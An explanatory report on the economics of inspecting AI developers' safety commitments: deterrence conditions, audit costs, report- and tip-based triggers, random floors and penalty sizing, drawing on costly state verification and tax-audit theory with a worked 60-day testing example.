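# How often to inspect AI developers, what should trigger an inspection, and how large penalties must be

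## Why checking AI developers' promises is costly

Developers of advanced AI systems promise to take certain safety measures, such as testing each new model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting the model's files from theft, or reporting serious incidents to a regulator. Some of these promises are written into law, some are part of agreements, and some appear only in the developer's public statements. Any such promise is a commitment, and failing to keep it is a breach. Outsiders can rarely tell from the product whether a developer has kept a commitment. To find out, they need an inspection, a costly check by a third party of whether the developer did what it promised.

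Examining every commitment at every AI developer would take more money and specialists than an inspector has, but without any inspections, developers would be free to drop any promise that had become expensive. An intermediate policy is to inspect some of the time and rely on penalties to deter violations. Economists have studied such policies since the 1970s, when Robert Townsend modelled a lender who pays to check a borrower's results only after a default. Models in which one party knows a fact and the other can learn it only by paying for a check are called costly state verification models. Later work on optimal auditing covered tax returns. Mathematicians had already developed inspection games in the 1960s to study arms-control treaties. These games model an inspector and a possible violator who each respond to the other.

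### What outsiders can and cannot find out

Some facts about a developer are easy to learn. Anyone can see when a model went on sale and whether a test report came out with it. Even the scale of a computing programme is hard to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, notes that satellite images and intelligence work can show the broad outlines of another state's investment in computing and power without its cooperation.

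Other facts cannot be checked at present, whatever the budget. Harack and colleagues judge that if states adopted rules today about what data centres compute, they could not verify compliance, though five years of serious effort could change that. They expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to stay hard to verify even then. Audits that would reliably catch a small training run concealed by a determined developer are also infeasible for now, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the most capable systems.

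Inspection policy matters for facts that outsiders can't observe freely but can establish by paying to investigate. Suppose a developer has promised to test a model for 60 days before release. The public can't see whether it did, but an inspector with access to the company's logs, records and staff can probably find out. This also depends on how the promise is worded. An inspector can establish little about a promise of "adequate testing", but can check dates and records against a promise of "60 days of testing on the version later released".

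### What an inspection costs

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" and give rough prices for them, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Rough cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000–600,000, for a few weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between stated policy and documents | Any intentional concealment |
| 2 | $1 million or more, for several months | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs |
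| 3 | Possibly several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Possibly several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques |

In January 2026 they thought the third level was very difficult at best and the fourth was not achievable. The prices are small for a company with billions in revenue, so a dollar budget reflects only part of what limits inspections.

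Few people can check AI developers' promises. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies and safety officials describe the AI research community as small and close-knit, and that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the developers. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, there is no real enforcement if the only experts able to audit AI systems work for the regulated companies. As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, but this would shrink the pool of auditors further, at least for a while.

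Computing can cost as much as staff. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI's offices in the summer of 2026 used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. That sum alone is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for a whole audit at the lowest level.

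How much computing an inspector needs depends on what else the developer provides. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks, varying the auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. Queries and computing mattered more than access to the internals for measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, but access was decisive for catching a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. A developer that wants to protect its model's internals could therefore offer more queries instead for some audits, but this substitution works worst in the task that most resembles hiding a breach. The models in that task were small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so the result is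 only weak evidence about large systems.

Delays caused by a review burden the developer. In June 2026 the US government effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market by placing them under export controls, and Fortune (2026) reports that it then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. This was closer to a temporary ban than to an inspection, but it shows that a government review can keep models off the market. The permitted length of a review is also negotiable. According to the technology news site TNW, a mandatory 90-day US review shrank to a voluntary 30-day window.

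Inspections can also expose trade secrets. METR, the evaluation group behind the OpenAI investigation, wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, The Decoder reports. Developers treat much of this as secret. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to competitors. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Another person told Reuters that the information a developer most wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.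 Where it does, protecting the secret makes the inspection less likely to find a problem.

Sealed computing environments may ease the conflict. Brundage and colleagues describe ones in which an auditor can run tests without being able to copy the model, though the trials so far have used only small systems outside production. In the meantime, the cost of an inspection should include the risk of exposure as well as staff, computing and delay, even though that risk doesn't appear in the inspector's budget.

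### What a breach can gain

The most obvious gain is time. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. At that pace, revenue grows by more than a third in the two months that a 60-day test delays a new product. Growth may not continue at this rate, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing, notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

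Lost time can also mean lost market share, which a developer may never win back. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down alone. A developer that believes this will value two months at far more than the sales it would make in that time.

The last part of the gain from breaking a promise is avoiding the cost of safeguards. A developer that skips a test saves staff time and computing, and also avoids finding a danger that might oblige it to build new protections or hold the model back. A developer can also break a promise without anyone deciding to. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a release date. Such pressure can shorten a 60-day test to 40 days.

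### The deterrence condition

Six quantities describe the problem. The last column gives their values for an invented case in which a developer gains $100 million by skipping a promised 60-day safety test.

| Symbol | Name and meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Inspection probability: the chance that a given period, report or release gets an inspection | to be found |
| d | Detection rate: the chance that an inspection finds a breach that is there | 0.8 |
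| p | Detection probability: the overall chance that a breach comes to light | q × 0.8 |
| G | Gain from breach: what the developer earns or saves by breaking the commitment | $100 million |
| F | Penalty: everything the developer loses when a breach comes to light, including fines, lost business and lost access | varies |
| c | Inspection cost: staff, computing, delay and exposed secrets, per inspection | $2 million |

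When only inspections can reveal a breach, the chance of catching it is p = q × d, where q is the chance that an inspection covers it and d is the chance that the inspection then detects it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and finds a fault in an examined control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit, and 0.686 over three annual audits if the fault stays in place. The book concludes that inspectors should raise the detection rate or choose their targets better, and not simply add auditors. The arithmetic alone does not favour raising d over raising q, since a 10% rise in either has the same effect on p, and a detection rate of 0.8 can rise by only a quarter. The better argument for raising d is that automated checks can do it at almost no extra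 cost.

The deterrence condition follows from comparing two choices. A developer that keeps its commitment gains nothing extra and loses nothing. A developer that breaks it gains G for certain and loses F with probability p, so its expected profit from the breach is G − p × F. The breach does not pay when that figure is zero or less:

p × F ≥ G, or equivalently F ≥ G/p.

This version lets the developer keep the gain after getting caught, which fits a head start over rivals. Sometimes the authorities can take the gain away too, for instance by ordering a product off the market before it has earned anything. The developer then enjoys G only if nobody finds the breach, and its expected profit is (1 − p) × G − p × F. Setting this to zero or less gives

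F ≥ G(1 − p)/p,

where F now stands for the loss on top of the forfeited gain. The required penalty is lower than before by exactly G. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a study of AI agents that must justify their actions to an auditor, has a condition of the same form with one more term, for any difference in cost between preparing a compliant report and a misleading one. When the two cost the same, the term drops out.

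Neither version includes the harm a breach might do to the public. The penalty needed to deter a breach depends on what the developer stands to gain from it, so skipping a vital test and skipping a trivial one require the same penalty if they save the same money. Greater harm is a reason to leave a wider margin for error when setting the penalty.

### The example in numbers

Suppose the penalty is $500 million. To satisfy the condition, p must be at least 100/500 = 0.2. An inspection finds a breach 80% of the time, so q must be at least 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one release in four. Expected spending on inspections is then 0.25 × $2 million = $0.5 million per release.

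| Penalty F | Required q | Expected inspection spending per release | Required q if the developer also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 million | 1 | $2 million | 0.56 |
| $250 million | 0.5 | $1 million | 0.36 |
| $500 million | 0.25 | $0.5 million | 0.21 |
| $1 billion | 0.125 | $0.25 million | 0.11 |

Even if every release is inspected (q = 1), there is a one in five chance of missing the breach, so the penalty must be at least $125 million to deter a developer that keeps its gain. If the developer forfeits the gain when caught, a penalty of $25 million on top of that is enough. Each doubling of the penalty halves the number of inspections needed, which would favor enormous penalties and almost no inspections if there were no limits on what a developer can be made to pay.

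The detection rate, d, is the most doubtful figure. $2 million buys roughly the second level of audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme. Auditors at that level can confirm that a company followed its own release procedure but cannot catch long-running concealment, so a rate of 0.8 is plausible for a careless breach but optimistic for a hidden one. If the true rate is 0.4, inspecting a quarter of releases gives a probability of catching the breach, p, of only 0.1. The expected penalty then falls to $50 million, and the breach earns $50 million on average. If no inspector can establish the relevant facts, d is zero and more inspections don't help. Leaks and whistleblowers reduce the number of inspections needed. An independent 10% chance that an insider reveals the breach would cut the share of releases that must be inspected, q, from 0.25 to about 0.14.

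The assumed gain of $100 million is almost certainly too low for the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The assumed gain is less than 1% of the roughly $13 billion that Anthropic would take in over 60 days at that rate. If the gain were ten times as large, the penalty would also have to be ten times as large at the same inspection probability.

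Delay could also easily cost far more than the inspection itself. If 60 days are worth $100 million to the developer, one day is worth about $1.7 million, nearly as much as the $2 million assumed for c. That figure therefore makes sense only if inspectors work during the test or after release and cause almost no delay.

### How often, on what trigger, with what penalty

The example uses the same inspection probability for every release. An inspector could instead raise the probability after a trigger, meaning a report, event or signal such as an employee complaint. Three choices are therefore linked: how often to inspect, what should trigger an inspection, and how large the penalty must be.

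Theorists can work out which combinations deter a breach at the least cost, and under which assumptions. The example tacitly assumes that the developer believes the inspector will examine a quarter of releases. But if the penalty deters every breach, an inspector that dislikes spending $2 million to find nothing has a reason to stop inspecting. Dropping the assumption can change the answer considerably. In the model of *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a larger penalty leads the auditor to check less often and does not change the rate of good behaviour.

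Calculations and simulations turn such results into sample sizes and budgets and show which inputs matter most, but the answers are only as accurate as the guesses for d and G. Experimenters can test whether people behave as the condition assumes by varying the chance of an audit and the size of a fine separately, but their participants play for small sums and do not run companies.

Inspection records from other industries and from treaties cover real organisations with money at stake, but they are hard to interpret because inspectors tend to visit places they already suspect and the records omit breaches that nobody found. Cases at AI developers are the most direct evidence on access, cost and the penalties that authorities actually impose. However, these cases are few and recent, and too many of them depended on the developer's consent to support an estimate of how often developers break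 their commitments.

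## Theory: what should trigger an inspection

An inspector that picks releases at random spends part of its budget on developers that had no reason to lie. Triggers can direct inspections to cases where developers would gain from lying or where a breach is likely. Most economic research on this subject assumes a binding inspection rule, meaning that the inspector announces how it will respond to each report or signal and then does so even when it would rather save the money.

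### Checking only the low reports

The idea comes from finance. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, set out to explain why so many contracts are simple. Many bonds pay a fixed sum however well the company does, and many insurance policies leave small losses uncovered. The model has an entrepreneur and an investor who deal with each other in four steps:

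1. Before anyone knows how a project will turn out, they agree on a payment for every possible result and on which results will lead to a check.
2. The entrepreneur alone learns the result.
3. The entrepreneur asks for a check or stays silent. A check costs money and reveals the result without error.
4. After a check, the entrepreneur pays what the contract requires for that result. Without one, the entrepreneur can pay the smallest amount that the contract allows for any unchecked result, and will do so.

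Step 4 rules out most contracts. The payment must be a single fixed sum whenever there is no check, because otherwise the entrepreneur would always claim the unchecked result with the lowest payment. To give the entrepreneur a reason to ask for a check when the contract calls for one, the payment after a check plus the cost of the check must be less than that fixed sum. Townsend proves, under either of two sets of assumptions about checking costs, that the best contract of this kind calls for a check only when the result falls below some cut-off.

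This is a debt contract. The fixed sum is the promised repayment, a result too low to cover it is a default, and the check is the bankruptcy proceeding. Similarly, an insurance customer files a claim, and the insurer examines it, only when the loss exceeds the deductible.

In *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, Gale and Hellwig (1985) also found that standard debt is the best contract under which a borrower has no reason to lie. They added that the prospect of a costly bankruptcy reduces investment below its ideal level. Villamil's lecture notes, *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* (2005), explain that when both sides care only about average returns, debt is the best contract because it needs the fewest checks for a given expected repayment.

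For example, suppose a project returns anything from $0 to $100 with equal probability, and the lender must receive $32 on average, before paying for checks. If the lender takes everything in a default, a promised repayment of $40 is enough. The lender gets $40 in 60% of cases and an average of $20 in the other 40%, when the borrower defaults and the lender has to check. If the lender instead takes only half of what a defaulting borrower has, the promised repayment must rise to about $53 to bring in the same $32. The borrower then defaults more often, and the lender has to check 53% of the time.

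This result helps an inspector decide which reports should trigger an inspection. Low reports should, because they reduce what the entrepreneur owes and the entrepreneur might fake them. The investor can accept a high report without inspecting, since it only costs the entrepreneur money.

### Why random checks cost less

Under a debt contract, the investor checks after every default. Townsend showed that fewer checks can keep the entrepreneur honest. Suppose a project can have only a high or a low result, and the contract requires a check after every low report. An entrepreneur who reports a high result as low is certain to be caught, and so strictly prefers to tell the truth. Because the preference is strict, the investor can check slightly fewer low reports without changing the entrepreneur's choice, and the two sides can share the savings. The worse off a caught liar can be made, the fewer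 checks are needed, and with no limit on the punishment, the probability of a check could approach zero.

Townsend called this finding a major criticism of the scheme in which checks are certain, but could establish little about the best random scheme beyond the two-result example. The finding also weakens the explanation of debt because, as Villamil points out, payments under the best random contracts usually vary with the result. Inspectors of AI developers don't need to explain debt contracts, so for them the finding is good news.

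Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article about this research, describes a cut-off rule that the economists Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde had studied. Under this rule, the tax authority audits everyone who reports an income below a certain level and nobody else. This raises more revenue at less cost than auditing returns at random. However, a taxpayer with a high income can safely report an income exactly at the cut-off, so the authority audits only people who have no incentive to lie.

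In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) worked out the most efficient scheme for an authority that can choose the taxes, the audit probabilities and what happens after an audit. The initial payment rises with reported wealth, and the chance of an audit falls. Taxpayers who understate their wealth more are therefore more likely to be audited, and there is no longer a safe level to which everyone can lower their report. Taxpayers found truthful in an audit get a rebate. Mookherjee and Png (1989) reached similar conclusions about random audits and rewards for truth in taxation and insurance.

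Rewards work because deterrence depends on the gap between what an honest person and a liar receive after an audit. If the law or the liar's wealth caps the penalty, the authority can still widen the gap from the other side. Applied to AI developers, a reward R for passing an inspection changes the deterrence condition to

q × d × (F + R) ≥ G.

An inspected developer collects the reward R unless the inspector catches it lying. With the running example's gain of $100 million, detection rate of 0.8 and penalty of $500 million, a reward of $100 million lowers the required inspection probability from 0.25 to about 0.21. For each report, this saves roughly $80,000 in inspection costs but adds about $21 million in expected rewards.

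The trade makes sense only if developers fund the rewards themselves, for instance through a filing fee. Taxpayers do this in Border and Sobel's scheme by making higher initial payments. Border told the Caltech magazine that he did not expect rebates ever to become part of tax law, partly because honest people who were not audited would get nothing. Honest AI developers who were not inspected would have the same complaint.

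### Reports about dangerous models

Suppose the rules require the 60-day test only for models above a danger threshold, and each developer must report whether a new model is above or below it. A developer with a dangerous model gains $100 million by reporting "below" and skipping the test. A developer with a harmless model gains nothing by reporting "above", because it would then have to run an unnecessary test. Developers therefore have a reason to lie only when the false report is "below", so the inspector can accept "above" reports without checking them.

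If 70% of reports are "below", inspecting all of them costs 0.7 × $2 million = $1.4 million per release. Inspecting a random quarter of them costs $0.35 million. At that rate, as before, the chance of discovery is 0.2 and a $500 million penalty is just enough to deter a false report. Inspecting a quarter of all releases, whatever the developer reported, would cost $0.5 million and would not deter false reports any better.

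The saving is easily lost, though. A developer that honestly reports "above" must still run the test, and it could gain by stopping after 40 days and reporting that the test is complete. If the inspector examines a quarter of these completion reports too, the extra cost is 0.3 × 0.25 × $2 million = $0.15 million, which brings the total back to $0.5 million. The report trigger saves money only where honest "above" reporters need little further checking, perhaps because an outside laboratory runs the test.

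Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend the logic to many reporters and many possible reports. In their model each report brings a benefit, the authority announces an audit probability for each report, and a liar who gets audited pays a penalty. The temptation to make a false report k is

benefit of k − (audit probability of k × penalty for k).

The authority keeps everyone honest by setting the probability of auditing each report just high enough that a false report is never worth more than the smallest benefit anyone can get by telling the truth. It never needs to audit the report that earns this smallest benefit.

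The probability of inspecting a report should rise in proportion to how much the report saves the developer. In the running example, suppose a "high" danger report leads to the full 60-day test, a "medium" report leads to a shorter test that saves the developer $60 million, and a "low" report leads to no test and saves $100 million. If the penalty is $500 million and the detection rate is 0.8, the inspector should examine none of the "high" reports, 15% of the "medium" reports and 25% of the "low" ones.

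Das and colleagues also show why an inspector should set the audit probability slightly above the break-even point. They assume that agents who do equally well by lying or telling the truth will do whatever is worst for the authority. In their two-report illustration, everyone lies when the audit probability is below one quarter and everyone tells the truth when it is above. The authority's payoff is 0.25 at exactly one quarter, but it approaches 1.875 as the probability falls toward one quarter from above. The running example also sits at break-even, so a cautious inspector would examine slightly more of the "below" reports, perhaps 27% or 30%, to guard against lying.

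A fixed budget creates another danger, because when a tax authority can afford only so many audits, each taxpayer's chance of an audit depends on what the other taxpayers do. *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) describes this congestion effect. Das and colleagues calculate the budget below which universal lying can sustain itself however the authority allocates its audits.

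Suppose there are 20 releases a year, 14 harmless and 6 dangerous, and the inspector can make four inspections. If every developer is honest, 14 report "below" and each has a 29% chance of being inspected, which is enough to deter lying. If three developers lie, there are 17 "below" reports, the chance falls to 24%, and the expected penalty drops to $94 million. Lying is then profitable, so the others have a reason to lie too. If all 20 developers report "below", the chance is only 20%. The inspector needs more than five inspections a year to rule this out, although 3.5 would be enough if every developer could count on the others to be honest.

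Das and colleagues find that an authority gains nothing by adjusting audit rates after seeing the year's reports instead of fixing them in advance, provided that penalties rise proportionally no faster than benefits from one report to the next. But they model a very large population, in which no single report noticeably changes the total. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI systems, so one company's report could visibly change the total. The paper leaves small groups, and audits that sometimes err, to future work.

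In some of their simulations, the cheapest outcome for the authority is to let some agents lie. This can happen, for instance, when most agents would truthfully make the most favourable report anyway, so the authority would have to audit many honest people to deter a few liars. A regulator that counts only money might accept this. But one false report about a dangerous model could do more harm than many inspections would cost, which makes tolerating lies harder to defend.

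### When developers compete for a prize

Several developers might compete for a single award, such as a government contract or a place in a fast-track review, and each would report that its system is the safest. The government may be unable to fine a developer that exaggerates, but it can withhold the award.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) derives the best rule for choosing a winner when a check reveals the truth and no money changes hands. The organiser names one favoured contestant and a threshold in advance. If no other contestant's claim is above the threshold, the favoured contestant wins and the organiser checks nobody. Otherwise the organiser checks whoever makes the highest claim, and that contestant wins only if the claim is true.

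The intuition comes from improving a simple rule, which is to check the highest claim every time. This rule would keep everyone honest, but it wastes a check when even the highest claim is worth less than the check costs. In those cases, the organiser may as well give the prize to someone chosen beforehand. That person's claim then matters only when a rival has made a high claim, so it needs no check otherwise.

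Suppose there are two contestants whose true values lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If a check costs 2, the organiser should check nobody when the rival's value is below 20, which happens in a fifth of contests. If a check costs 8, the organiser should check nobody in two fifths of contests.

Other things equal, the contestant who is most expensive to check is the most likely to be the favourite, because favouring that contestant avoids the most expensive checks. This result fits AI badly because checking costs are fixed in the model, while an AI developer can make itself harder to inspect by keeping poor records or restricting access. A government that followed the result would reward developers for doing so. It could avoid this by charging the developer for the inspection, or by making access a condition of entry.

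A check before the award may also be impossible. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models an organiser who learns the truth at no cost, but only after awarding the prize, and can then destroy only part of its value. Suppose a government learns two years into a five-year contract that the developer lied about its safety record. It can cancel the remaining three fifths, so the liar keeps two fifths of the prize. The least safe bidder must therefore have at least two fifths of the safest bidder's chance of winning, or it would do better to pose as the safest.

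The weaker the penalty, the less weight the organiser can give to contestants' claims. With few contestants, the best rule is to pick the one with the highest claim, but to treat all claims above an upper limit as equal and all claims below a lower limit as equal. With many, the organiser shortlists everyone above a single threshold and a random share of those below it, then draws the winner by lot. Beyond some number, extra contestants bring no benefit. A cap on penalties therefore limits how far a government can rely on what developers say about themselves, even when checks cost nothing.

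### Tips and incidents

A developer's report is only one possible trigger. Employees may complain, customers may notice strange behaviour, and an accident may show that a safeguard was missing. Legal duties to report incidents provide more signals, as do reduced penalties for developers that report their own breaches.

Mookherjee and Png (1992), in *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, compare monitoring, which takes place regardless of how serious an offence is, with investigation, which can depend on severity. Where victims and witnesses do not adequately report some offences, or investigation is too expensive, the authority has to monitor as well. They conclude that the authority should deter small offences through monitoring alone, with fines that rise with severity. For large offences, it should set the maximum fine and vary the rate of investigation. Under this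 approach, an AI developer that filed its test results a week late would face routine checks and a modest fine. A credible tip that a developer had skipped the test would lead to an investigation, with the largest penalty available if the tip proved correct.

Inspecting in response to good tips can catch more breaches than random inspection, at a much lower cost. Suppose that a tip follows 40% of breaches and 2% of periods in which the developer complied, and that the inspector inspects after every tip and at no other time. The inspector then catches 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of breaches. For a compliant developer, the expected cost is 0.02 × $2 million = $0.04 million per period. Randomly inspecting a quarter of periods costs more than twelve times as much and catches only 20% of breaches. A penalty of about $313 million would be enough to deter breaches, compared with $500 million under random inspection.

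The proportion of tips that are correct depends on how common breaches are. If developers commit a breach in 5% of periods, about half of tips are correct. If they do so in 1% of periods, about one in six is correct. If the rule deters every breach, all tips are false alarms and inspections find nothing. An inspector that judged tips by their success rate would therefore trust them less as the rule deterred more breaches.

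Tax authorities face a similar problem when they use statistical predictions to choose whom to audit. Caspi, Goldin and colleagues (2024) show in *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions* that the best selection depends on how uncertain each prediction is, as well as on how predicted evasion varies among taxpayers. An inspector of AI developers would start with very uncertain predictions, since nobody has measured how often tips about these developers prove correct. The 40% and 2% are assumptions.

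The average of 0.32 is also misleading because it combines breaches that produce a tip, which the inspector catches 80% of the time, with breaches that produce none, which the inspector never catches. A developer often knows which kind it is committing. If three trusted managers can alter a test record without anyone else noticing, they have no chance of being caught, so no penalty will deter them.

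A developer can also make tips rarer by limiting the number of staff who see test results, threatening those who talk, or keeping incident logs vague. At a penalty of $500 million, deterrence fails once fewer than 25% of breaches lead to a tip. If the developer cuts the rate from 40% to 20%, the expected penalty falls to $80 million and the developer gains $20 million per breach on average. Relying on tips alone therefore gives developers a reason to suppress them.

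The usual remedy is a random floor, meaning that the inspector also examines some share of the periods without a tip.

| Share of tip-free periods inspected | Expected cost per compliant period | Detection probability, average breach | Detection probability, silent breach | Penalty needed to deter a silent breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.04 million | 0.32 | 0 | None is enough |
| 5% | $0.14 million | 0.34 | 0.04 | $2.5 billion |
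| 10% | $0.24 million | 0.37 | 0.08 | $1.25 billion |
| 25% | $0.53 million | 0.44 | 0.20 | $500 million |

A small floor costs little, but with a penalty of $500 million it does not deter a breach that the developer is sure no one will report. Fully deterring such breaches takes the same 25% rate as before, and the tips then save nothing. A modest floor with a much larger penalty for developers that suppress evidence is probably better. The larger penalty also makes suppression risky, since any employee whom a developer pressures to keep quiet might send a tip.

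A floor of random inspections could also help inspectors decide what else to inspect, whether or not it deters breaches. In the 1980s, according to the Caltech article, the US tax authority ran about 50,000 random, line-by-line audits every two or three years and used the results to build the scoring rule that selected other returns for audit. Random inspections of AI developers could show how many breaches occur without a tip and which signals are worth following. But with only a few dozen major releases a year, this would take a long time.

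### How well the assumptions hold

All the report-based rules assume that the reporter knows the truth. An entrepreneur knows how much money a project made, but a developer may not know whether its model is above a danger threshold until it has run expensive tests. If a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is dangerous and reports "below" without testing further, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.2 × $500 million = $30 million, far less than the $100 million it gains. A rule that deters developers from knowingly lying therefore does not stop them from avoiding the tests. The commitment should include a duty to run a specified set of preliminary tests and keep the results, so that skipping them is a breach that an inspector can prove.

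The threshold also has to be clear. The Caltech article notes that the tax code has so many grey areas that an audit often cannot establish a person's true income. "Dangerous" is a vaguer concept than income. If a developer and an inspector can reasonably disagree about whether a model is over the threshold, many false reports will end in a dispute and no penalty, which has the same effect as a lower detection rate. A threshold based on computing power or a score on a named test is easier to enforce, though it may miss models that are dangerous in other ways.

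Townsend and Ben-Porath et al. assume that a check always reveals the truth. The running example allows for missed breaches but not for false accusations. If an inspection wrongly finds a breach in 5% of honest cases, honesty becomes less attractive, so the required inspection probability rises from 0.25 to about 0.27. An honest developer that reports "below" then faces an expected loss of nearly $7 million, more than three times the cost of an inspection. An appeal or a second inspection before any large penalty would be worth paying for.

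Missed breaches are probably the greater problem, because they are not spread evenly. beSpacific's *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, which reproduces the abstract of a study that used US tax authority data, reports that random audits miss most evasion through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses, both of which matter a great deal among the highest earners. So the people with the most to gain were also the hardest to catch. If the same holds for AI developers, a floor of random inspections will mainly find careless breaches, and a single detection rate of 0.8 will be too high for the developers with the most to gain.

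Finally, the inspector must carry out the inspections it has committed to, even though it has a reason to stop once everyone complies. Debt contracts have the same defect, since they are not efficient after the event, as Villamil notes. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Mookherjee (1989) finds that a government can get the same results as a binding rule by delegating audits to a manager with a suitable incentive scheme.

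Automation is another way to bind an inspector. According to the Caltech article, the US tax system comes closest to a binding rule when a computer compares tax returns with employers' wage reports, because everyone knows that a discrepancy will lead to an audit. An inspector of AI developers could similarly use a computer to automatically compare a developer's declared training runs with the computing that cloud companies say they supplied. By contrast, the tax authority keeps the scoring rule for its other audits secret. Secrecy makes a trigger harder to evade, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspector follows the rule it announced.

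## Theory: how large the penalty must be

Under the deterrence condition, an inspector can inspect less often if the penalty is larger. Inspections use up staff and computing, while a fine only moves money from the developer to the state, so the largest possible penalty seems best. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) concluded that if offenders care only about the average punishment, society loses least by lowering the chance of conviction almost to zero and raising the punishment to match.

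| Inspection probability q | Detection probability p | Penalty F needed | Expected inspection spending per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | $125 million | $2 million |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | $500 million | $0.5 million |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | $1.25 billion | $0.2 million |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | $12.5 billion | $0.02 million |

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005), a survey of the field, gives the proof that the best fine takes all the offender's wealth. If the fine F is lower than that, the state can raise it and spend less on enforcement, which lowers the probability p of catching the offender, so that p × F stays the same. Offenders then behave as before, and the state saves money.

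In the running example, though, inspecting less often saves little money. Inspecting one release in ten instead of every release saves $1.8 million per release but raises the penalty by more than $1.1 billion. If the larger penalty has side effects that cost more than $1.8 million per release on average, the change is not worth making. A shortage of qualified inspectors would make the saving worth more than $1.8 million. The argument also assumes a binding inspection rule. Without one, a larger penalty may lead to fewer inspections.

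### Developers that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a party unable to pay the full amount for which a court finds it liable has too little reason to be careful, because it ignores any loss beyond what it owns. A developer with $300 million in assets can pay only $300 million of a $1.25 billion fine, so the inspector must examine 42% of releases to deter a breach. If the developer has less than $125 million, even inspecting every release would not deter a breach.

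A developer can use its gain from a breach to help pay the fine. A start-up with $50 million in the bank that earns $100 million by skipping the test can pay $150 million, so inspecting 83% of its releases would deter it. If it has already spent the $100 million on computing when the inspector arrives, it can pay only $50 million, and no inspection rate would deter it.

A rich company can also make itself look poor, for instance by releasing its models through a subsidiary with few assets. Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining the party that controls the offender when the offender cannot pay, because otherwise the two jointly escape part of the fine. They set the fine for falsely claiming poverty at the original fine divided by the chance that the claim is audited. An authority that audited half of such claims would charge $1 billion for evading a $500 million fine. The larger fine helps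 only if the company has hidden assets that the authority can reach.

The risk of bankruptcy also distorts the choices of companies that could pay a penalty. A developer that expects to fail unless it launches before its rivals has little to lose from a ruinous penalty. It has a good chance of surviving if it breaks the rules and almost none if it complies, and raising a penalty that would already ruin it doesn't change those odds.

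### Keeping small breaches small

If every breach carries the largest possible penalty, a developer that has decided to commit a small breach may as well commit a large one. Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) made this point against Becker with the example of a thief who loses a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the incentive to choose the lesser offence.

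Suppose a rival's launch date makes the last 20 days of the 60-day test unusually expensive. Skipping them is worth $150 million to the developer, and also skipping the first 40 is worth another $60 million. The inspector examines a quarter of releases, so p is 0.2.

| | Skip 20 days | Skip all 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $150 million | $210 million |
| Profit if any breach costs $500 million | $50 million | $110 million |
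| Profit if each missing day costs $8.3 million | $117 million | $110 million |

Neither schedule deters this developer, but it skips the whole test under the flat penalty and runs 40 days of it under the daily one. The daily schedule is a weaker deterrent to short breaches. A developer that would gain $50 million by stopping 20 days early keeps its promise under the flat penalty but breaks it under the daily one. The daily schedule is therefore the better choice if almost all the danger comes from models that nobody has tested at all, but not if testers usually find the danger in the last 20 days.

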